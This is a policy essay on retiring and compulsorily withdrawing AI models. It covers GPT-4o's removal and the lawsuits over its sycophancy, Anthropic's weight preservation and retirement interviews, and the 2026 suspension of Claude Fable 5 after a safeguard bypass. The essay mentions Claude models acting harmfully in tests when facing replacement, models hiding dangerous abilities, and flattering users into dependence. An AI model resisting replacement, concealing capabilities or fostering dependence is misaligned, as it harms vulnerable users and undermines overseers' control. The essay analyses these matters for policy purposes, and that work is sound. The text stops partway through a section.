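Some people want to keep using a model after its support period ends. Users who have grown attached to a model want it back in the app they open every day. Researchers want to repeat old experiments or compare old models with new ones. Others think that a model may have interests, and that its developer should consider them before switching it off. These groups need very different things. A researcher might need an old model for one week a year, while someone worried about the model's interests might settle for a stored copy of its weights.

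### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users the same day. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Within hours of GPT-4o's withdrawal, thousands of users were posting petitions and complaints, as Lai (2026) recounts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days Altman gave in and restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that Altman said OpenAI would watch how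 many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it.

The restored service differed somewhat from the original. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since tried to build that warmth into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

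The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but that assumption is probably too low for a service that claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying customers, so its share among people who could choose it must have been higher than 0.1%.

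Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Users kept their old conversations, but a newer model answered in them. Developers could still use dated snapshots of GPT-4o through the API, and some users tried to use the original model this way to train their own replacement.

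OpenAI didn't cite any harm when it announced the retirement, so this was not a withdrawal. But it took the model away from the people most likely to depend on it emotionally and left it available to developers. That would be consistent with concern about dependence, but also with most ordinary users having switched to other models while API customers were still paying for this one.

### The lawsuits

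On 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his loved ones and become his "suicide coach". It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Seven more followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs in those suits claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

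Ten days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve such cases. In a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs blame the product's design: a memory that stored intimate details, a manner that imitated human empathy, a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt, and availability at any hour. The protesters were asking OpenAI to bring back similar qualities. That makes GPT-4o a harder case than a model with a faulty safeguard, because OpenAI could hardly remove the features the plaintiffs objected to without losing much of what the protesters loved.

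The litigation has kept growing. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more. By 1 December, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to make users dependent.

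Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which doesn't require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually seen software that way. Claims of negligence and wrongful death will probably depend on whether the families can prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when a person was already in distress before talking to it.

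So the suits are serious allegations rather than findings, and they can't show how common the harm was. Most people harmed by a chatbot will never sue, and some who do may be wrong about the cause. Not all the cases concern GPT-4o. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) describes one of the newest, over a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the family is right, withdrawing GPT-4o did not end the hazard.

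Some evidence comes from OpenAI and one of its employees. In August 2025, the company listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It had also reversed a GPT-4o update that April because the update made the model too flattering. In November, an OpenAI employee wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that they hoped it would die soon, though one employee's post isn't the company's assessment.

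### What the protesters asked for

Wu's study of the Keep4o protest, named after its hashtag, is the largest so far, covering 61,846 original posts on X by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and rules and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to apply them to each post. Activity peaked around the final retirement in February, well above the first wave in August.

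About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an adequate replacement. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.

Nearly half of the posts contained a specific demand. The table gives the share of those posts that contained each demand, and a post could contain several.

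| Demand | Share |
|---|---|
| The provider should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop changing the model's behaviour, for example by rerouting conversations | 21% |
| Let users choose their model and refuse a switch | 20% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or let people run it themselves | 4% |
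| Compensate users | 1% |

Longer notice would therefore have met only a small part of what these users wanted. Their demand to stop changing the model's behaviour is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a hazardous model in service with better safeguards. Moving emotional conversations to another model was meant to protect users, but it became one of their complaints.

These figures describe committed protesters, who posted about ten times each on average, not GPT-4o's users in general. Wu has also only partly checked the sorting. One person and five AI models each re-sorted 200 posts by reason. For the six main reasons, the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu hasn't yet run the same check on the demands, so the percentages in the table could change.

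In Lai's closer study of the first nine days, two researchers read all 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called losing it "without prior notice" a huge blow. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. That is plausible, but as Lai acknowledges, the study can show only that language about losing choice and language about rights tended to appear together.

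Users writing in other languages reacted similarly. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared Japanese and English comments, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model again.

Researchers disagree about why users protested. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) attributes the protest to grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were worse. It also relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern. Wu's results suggest that grief is too narrow an explanation, since many posts were about fairness and poor replacements. But people don't always know why they want something, and Wu notes that the study measures stated reasons, not motives.

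None of these studies tracked how users fared after the retirement. The closest evidence comes from companion apps. Lai describes a 2024 study by Banks of people who used Soulmate, an AI companion service that shut down. Some grieved as if for a death, while others tried to recreate their companion on another service. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks a friendly chatbot can help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that losing it may feel to some like losing a friend. Removing a model can therefore hurt some of the people the removal is supposed to protect, though it is still unknown whether it hurts them more than keeping the model would.

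### What researchers lose

Retiring a hosted model removes part of the scientific record. Suppose a researcher found in 2025 that a model went along with a user's delusion in 40 of 100 test conversations, and in 2027 another researcher finds that its successor does so in only 10. The new model may be safer, or the second researcher may have graded the answers more leniently. Running the old model through the new test would settle the question in an afternoon. If the provider has retired it, the second researcher can regrade any saved answers but can't find out how the old model would have answered a new question.

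Outside researchers have already lost the ability to test the version of GPT-4o that people were talking to in 2025, when the protest and the first lawsuits began. OpenAI offered the version then in ChatGPT to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest, and in March 2025 it said it planned to bring the same improvements to a fixed snapshot. It removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. Wu found in August that the newest fixed snapshot still dated from November 2024. So researchers can't check independently whether the 2025 version was more sycophantic than the snapshots that remain.

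Wu's own study has the same problem. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o mini in January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat the sorting with the model that did it.

Even sceptics of Anthropic's preservation policy accept that researchers lose something when a model is retired. Anthropic gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much research retirement prevents. Scientists who need a model that won't change or be withdrawn can use an open-weight one, but that doesn't help those studying how a particular product affected its users. Hazardous models are the most worth keeping for that research.

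### Whether a model's own interests count

In November 2025 Anthropic gave four reasons for softening how it retires models. The first two were that retirement harms users attached to a model and hinders research. The third was that some Claude models, in tests using fictional scenarios, had behaved harmfully when they faced replacement and were given no other recourse. The fourth, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

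Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, along with those of any models that have significant internal use after the promise was made. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to store the transcripts with the weights. Anthropic will record any preferences the model expresses about future models but doesn't promise to act on them.

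In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement, but they included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users who valued a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page for those users.

Claude Opus 3, which is still available to paying users, was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. Anthropic says it intends to grant API access "liberally" to people who apply. The model's interview answers included statements that it was "at peace" with retirement and interested in sharing its reflections. Anthropic suggested a blog and committed to posting an essay by the model every week for at least three months. Staff review each essay before publication but don't edit it.

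It's hard to know what such interviews reveal. Anthropic warns that the answers can depend on the context and on the model's trust in the company. Anthropic also says that part of the solution to harmful behaviour around replacement is to train models to relate to it more positively. A model trained that way would presumably sound calm about retirement, whatever its interests were.

It is also unclear what would have the interests that retirement might harm. If it is the weights, storing them may be enough. If it is a character that exists only while the model runs, storing the weights does little for it. If it is a single conversation, retirement hardly matters, because conversations end all the time while a model is in service.

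The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously and thinks some precaution is justified. That seems right for preserving weights, which cost little to store and can't be recovered once deleted. The argument is much weaker for continuing to run a model, which takes chips and engineers' time to protect interests that may not exist.

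Haggstrom, however, rejects the reason about harmful behaviour. He argues that if a company has to choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI, it should never have built and deployed that AI. This is persuasive as a rule about what to build, but it is less help to a company that already has such models and can reduce a risk with little effort. Still, a company that relied on placating its models instead of fixing them would support his objection.

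### Between full service and deletion

A provider that can't afford to keep every model in full service doesn't have to choose between that and deleting it.

| Option | Who can use the model | Known hazards that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Nobody outside the provider | A capability so dangerous that theft of the weights could be catastrophic |
| Researcher access | Approved researchers | Few, if the provider controls and monitors access |
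| Paid access | Any customer who pays | Harm to people who use the model in good faith; dangerous abilities that safeguards can't contain |
| Release of weights | Anyone | Any serious hazard that the provider's safeguards are holding back |

Storage has the fewest drawbacks, but Haggstrom describes a case in which even that would be reckless. A developer might discover, months after release, that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Tests before release may well miss such an ability, particularly if the model can hide it. The developer could stop serving the model immediately, but as long as the weights existed, somebody might steal them or an AI might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic might have to break its promise to keep model weights, and therefore shouldn't have made it.

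A reader commenting on his essay suggests keeping such weights offline in a secure facility, where researchers could study them until a fixed deletion date. If the facility were secure, this would be better than immediate deletion because researchers could learn how the dangerous ability arose. Either way, Anthropic could improve its promise by adding an exception for weights that are too dangerous to keep. Storing the weights of a model like GPT-4o endangers nobody, since its alleged harm comes from conversation.

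Storing a retired model's weights doesn't help users or scientists outside the company if they aren't allowed to run the model. Storage also lasts only as long as the company does. Anthropic's commitment to store weights doesn't provide for another organisation to take them over if Anthropic closes.

Researcher access would meet most of the scientific need at low cost, since a provider could load an old model for a few scheduled weeks a year. A model's vulnerability to jailbreaks or its sycophancy is no reason to refuse access, and may be what the researcher wants to study. But the provider would choose who gets access, and a company defending 33 lawsuits has an obvious motive to turn away someone who wants to measure how its model responds to people in crisis. An independent panel could decide on applications instead, and the provider could still object on security grounds.

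Most attached users want paid access. This suits a model such as Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic considered its best-aligned model at release, but not a model that harms the people who are fondest of it. A subscription doesn't protect anyone from sycophancy, and the provider would earn money from the dependence that the attorneys general complain about. Haggstrom calls the attachment to GPT-4o misguided and worries that the model reinforced its users' prejudices. Many of those users would find that condescending, and most may have come to no harm.

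For a model in that position, a provider could close the model to new users and minors and let other existing users stay until a fixed date a few months away. GPT-4o's subscribers got another six months after the first removal, but they learned the end date only in the last two weeks, so they had little chance to prepare. If the provider had good evidence that the model was endangering particular users, even a few months would be too long for those users.

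Releasing the weights would satisfy users who want to run GPT-4o themselves and researchers who want a permanent copy. It would also expose the provider's trade secrets, and nobody could reverse it if a hazard emerged later. If the model were a sycophantic companion, its most attached users would be the most likely to download it, and no one would be watching for signs of a crisis. Release makes most sense for an old model that has no serious known hazard and is weaker than the open-weight models already available.

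## The case for compulsory withdrawal of hazardous models

The provider of an old model decides whether to store it, rent it out or release its weights. Advocates of compulsory withdrawal would give a public authority the final decision when a model is dangerous.

### Why a provider may be slow to act

A provider that withdraws a popular model loses money immediately, and some of its customers may never come back. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for dealing with models found to be dangerous after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect developers to worry about their finances, reputation and legal position. A company that withdraws its model also risks falling behind a competitor that keeps a similar one running.

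The people at risk may have no connection with the provider. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients who miss their operations can't put pressure on the provider by cancelling a subscription. They could sue, but only after the harm, and they would first have to find out which model the criminals used.

A government can order every company with a comparable model to withdraw it at the same time, so that none gains by waiting. It may also have intelligence that the provider lacks, for instance that a foreign agency is using the model to plan attacks. However, Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the US government doesn't yet have a workable way to use classified intelligence when it tests models.

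Some developers support compulsory withdrawal, despite the objection that officials usually know less about a model than its developer does and could use the power to punish a company they dislike. In an essay on AI policy published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model (one of the most capable) if outside assessment finds the risks unacceptable (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June the government forced two of Anthropic's models out of service.

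### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safety classifiers to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such flaws.

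Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the news reached the government almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

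Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad.

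Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone from both. Its other models stayed available.

The two sides then met almost daily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a set of trusted organisations from the rule for Mythos 5, allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use the model again. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

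### How dangerous was the bypass?

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By his account, the government asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

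Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude, and one blamed its "recklessness" for the export controls (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

The distrust began before Fable 5's release. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The news outlet Semafor reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had gained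 access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't mentioned this when they discussed the bypass.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not "on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the bypass as narrow and said that the demonstration the company had reviewed turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known. The letter contained no specific details of the government's concern. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, which is compatible with Sacks's account if Amodei refused to take the model down rather than to fix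 it. Anthropic also objected that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, almost nobody could release a new model.

Anthropic had a lot to lose in this dispute. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the government wasn't neutral either. Earlier in the year it had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls, although Sacks denied that they were related to the earlier quarrel.

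Most outside opinion favoured Anthropic on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The government's best argument is that it couldn't know that Friday how dangerous the model was. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. One flaw in those safeguards is some evidence of others, and nobody could establish in an afternoon how serious this one was. That justifies a pause of a few days while independent testers investigate. The argument is much weaker after two weeks, especially if the tests have found nothing worse.

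### Whether export law covers a hosted model

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Existing regulations also let the department tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs a licence because foreign military intelligence might obtain its product. The department has often used such "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It can send one without public consultation, and Kessler told Congress that this one didn't need review by other departments.

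It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because a user in Canada never receives the weights. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from the Commerce Department's export bureau, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside the export rules. A bill before Congress would extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its supporters think existing law doesn't cover it.

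Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. Export rules cover "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A model's instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition. But most of what a model produces has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so this reading supports a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards can't be trusted to block the dangerous answers. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts as the political one.

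Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the directive. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, so judges may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

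### What the suspension achieved and what it cost

After the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic names could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. These are Anthropic's own tests, but the models are available to outsiders, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results.

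If the results are right, the suspension gave almost no protection against the abilities in the report, because an attacker could get them elsewhere the same evening. It may have protected people against a wider bypass that nobody had yet found, but by the end of June nobody had reported one that gave general access to Fable 5's hacking abilities.

The order changed how companies behave. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also opened a programme for anyone to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which says the suspension gave Anthropic a strong incentive to include them. On 26 June another developer released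 its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A person familiar with the order called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

Users had no notice, though they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, but the model was only three days old, so few businesses can have built much on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same observation about two earlier shutdowns, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. The same order against a model that had been in service for a year would have done far more damage.

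Mythos 5 was different because its users were mostly defenders looking for flaws before attackers found them. American organisations lost access to it for two weeks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments were relying on Mythos to check critical systems. The order excluded them whether or not anyone doubted their intentions. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week earlier, the Trump administration had issued a memorandum to prevent companies from cutting off AI systems that American national security depends on.

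The episode reflects badly on this particular order, but it doesn't show that governments should have no power to compel withdrawal. Officials had to rely on an export law, which let them restrict users by nationality, when the hazard they were worried about was what the model could do.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a power designed for the purpose. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how a case would normally build up:

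1. The AI Office asks the provider for documents, such as its safety tests and technical records.
2. If these don't settle the matter, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The provider has to give them access.
3. The office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about what it has tested and what it could change.
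4. The provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, for example to block a dangerous use. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the case.
5. If that fails, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. It can ask the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a withdrawal request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion. However, imposing a fine takes time, and the Commission cannot shut down a model itself, so a provider willing to pay could keep its model running for a while.

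The legal text is looser than this sequence suggests. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk. It doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal, and the dialogue is optional throughout. So in principle the Commission could ask for a model's withdrawal at once if this were "necessary and appropriate", though a court might well expect it to try a milder measure first, except in an emergency.

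The European Commission seems unlikely to order a withdrawal early on. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes informal compliance talks as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal measures for cases where talks aren't enough. It gives no example of a model that the Commission has asked a provider to withdraw. The unit that oversees the most capable models is also small. A report that Christoph cites recommended expanding the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

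Article 93 has two clear advantages over the American letter. It applies the same rules to every provider, and it provides an established way to end a case short of withdrawal. It is probably slower, though, unless the Commission is prepared to skip the early steps. It is also unclear how much Article 93 would help with a sycophantic chatbot. Systemic risk under the Act includes serious effects on public health, but the Commission would need evidence of harm on a very large scale.

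### American states and federal proposals

The main state laws on frontier AI focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three appears to let an official order a model out of service, although a state could still seek a court order under its general consumer-protection law.

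At federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When members of Congress asked what would happen if a company declined, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", which suggests that the bureau could put pressure on those that refuse.

Developers disagree about what should replace it. OpenAI has proposed compulsory government testing before release, but Khan notes that the testers couldn't block a model, and that a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic has proposed a regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block a model or reverse its release if it failed. Only Anthropic's proposal would cover hazards discovered after release. In June, it would also have given the company a test result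 to contest, instead of a letter without details.

### Measures short of withdrawal

Much of the damage from compulsory withdrawal comes from treating it as the only option. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out a range of "deployment corrections" for developers, building on an earlier list by Shevlane and colleagues. A public authority could also order most of these measures.

| Correction | What the provider does | Who feels it |
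|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks suspicious users, or admits only approved ones | The blocked users, or everyone not yet approved |
| Limit frequency | Caps the number of prompts, users or applications | Mainly heavy users |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters dangerous answers, stops customers from training the model further, or limits how long it works alone | People who need that ability |
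| Restrict uses | Bans high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing | Customers with those applications |
| Shut down | Removes the model, possibly until an independent review approves its return | Everyone |

A provider can combine restrictions on a model's use. In one of the scenarios in *Deployment corrections*, a company discovers that people are using its model to run automated political sabotage and steal trade secrets. The company keeps the model in service throughout, but brings back an hourly cap on prompts for most customers, exempting emergency services and energy companies it has already approved. It lifts the cap after several months, once it has identified the culprits and tightened its controls.

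Shutdown has to remain available because filters and restricted access can fail. In one scenario, attackers keep getting past a company's filters, and the model gives out instructions for a biological weapon faster than engineers can block them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the attackers could hack into those accounts. It therefore removes the model for everyone and helps safety-critical customers switch to simpler systems or human operators.

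In June 2026 the government applied the measures in the table in roughly reverse order. It began with a restriction on users that Anthropic could carry out only by shutting the models down. Two weeks later it allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 came back once Anthropic had tightened its filters. Starting with those two measures would have spared most users the shutdown. There was a precedent for a narrower restriction. Several weeks before the release, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecoms company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said it did so quickly.

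Graduated measures need preparation. A provider can't restrict access to approved customers unless it knows who its customers are, and it can't limit one dangerous ability unless it has a filter for it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers put the possible restrictions in their contracts and arrange fallbacks with customers in advance. An authority could require this of every provider of a frontier model, which would probably prevent more harm than sending letters faster.

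### Deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough

Part of the June dispute was that the two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria, two about what an attacker gains and two about how soon the jailbreak could lead to a real attack.

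For example, a researcher might find a prompt that makes a hosted model reveal previously unknown flaws in the software hospitals use for patient records.

| Criterion | Question | Invented case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No other public tool finds these flaws, and the answers would save an expert weeks | High |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | One kind of flaw in one kind of software | Low |
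| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does an attack take once someone has the technique? | One prompt, which usually works first time | High |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | The researcher needed months and has told only the provider | Low |

In a fuller draft from July, Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. The hospital case would presumably fall somewhere in the middle. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it, and they might raise this one because the draft lists a serious unknown flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

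A jailbreak's level can change while the model stays the same. If someone posted the prompt online, the discoverability score would jump. If several other public models could find the same flaws a year later, the capability gain would fall to zero and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0, however easy the prompt was to find or use. An order based on the scale should therefore expire unless the authority scores the jailbreak again.

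Anthropic intends the scale to guide a developer's own response. For the worst jailbreaks, it promises to start putting protective measures in place immediately, but not to withdraw the model. A legislature could go further. For example, it might let an authority suspend a model for three days at CJS-4 while independent testers confirm the score, but at CJS-3 only let it order the provider to fix the problem by a deadline.

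Someone independent would have to do the scoring. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably rate CJS-0, which would favour the company that drafted the scale. An agency that had already ordered a suspension would have the opposite bias. Industry has continued work on a common standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November. Anthropic's draft covers only hacking, so it couldn't trigger the withdrawal of a model that helps with biological weapons or encourages self-harm.

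Comparing each jailbreak with what is already available also means that a jailbreak in a well-protected model scores lower when attackers could use a poorly protected model instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, describes tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. The availability of weaker models is a sound reason not to withdraw a well-protected model alone, but an authority that looked at one model at a time could use the same reasoning to leave all of them in service. To avoid this, it would have to consider all models with the same dangerous ability together and start with the one that is easiest to misuse.

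## Does longer notice prevent breakage, and what does it cost in safety?

When an authority orders a model out of service or a provider retires one, someone has to decide how much warning users get. Supporters of long notice say it gives customers time to switch models before their programs fail. Sceptics say most customers do nothing until something breaks, so longer notice mainly gives a hazardous model more time to do harm. Both claims depend on what developers do after an announcement, and Kim has the best data on that.

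### Most developers move after the model has gone

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) that moved a program off a retired model, and found 22,555 from 2024 to 2026, across 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements on the official lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

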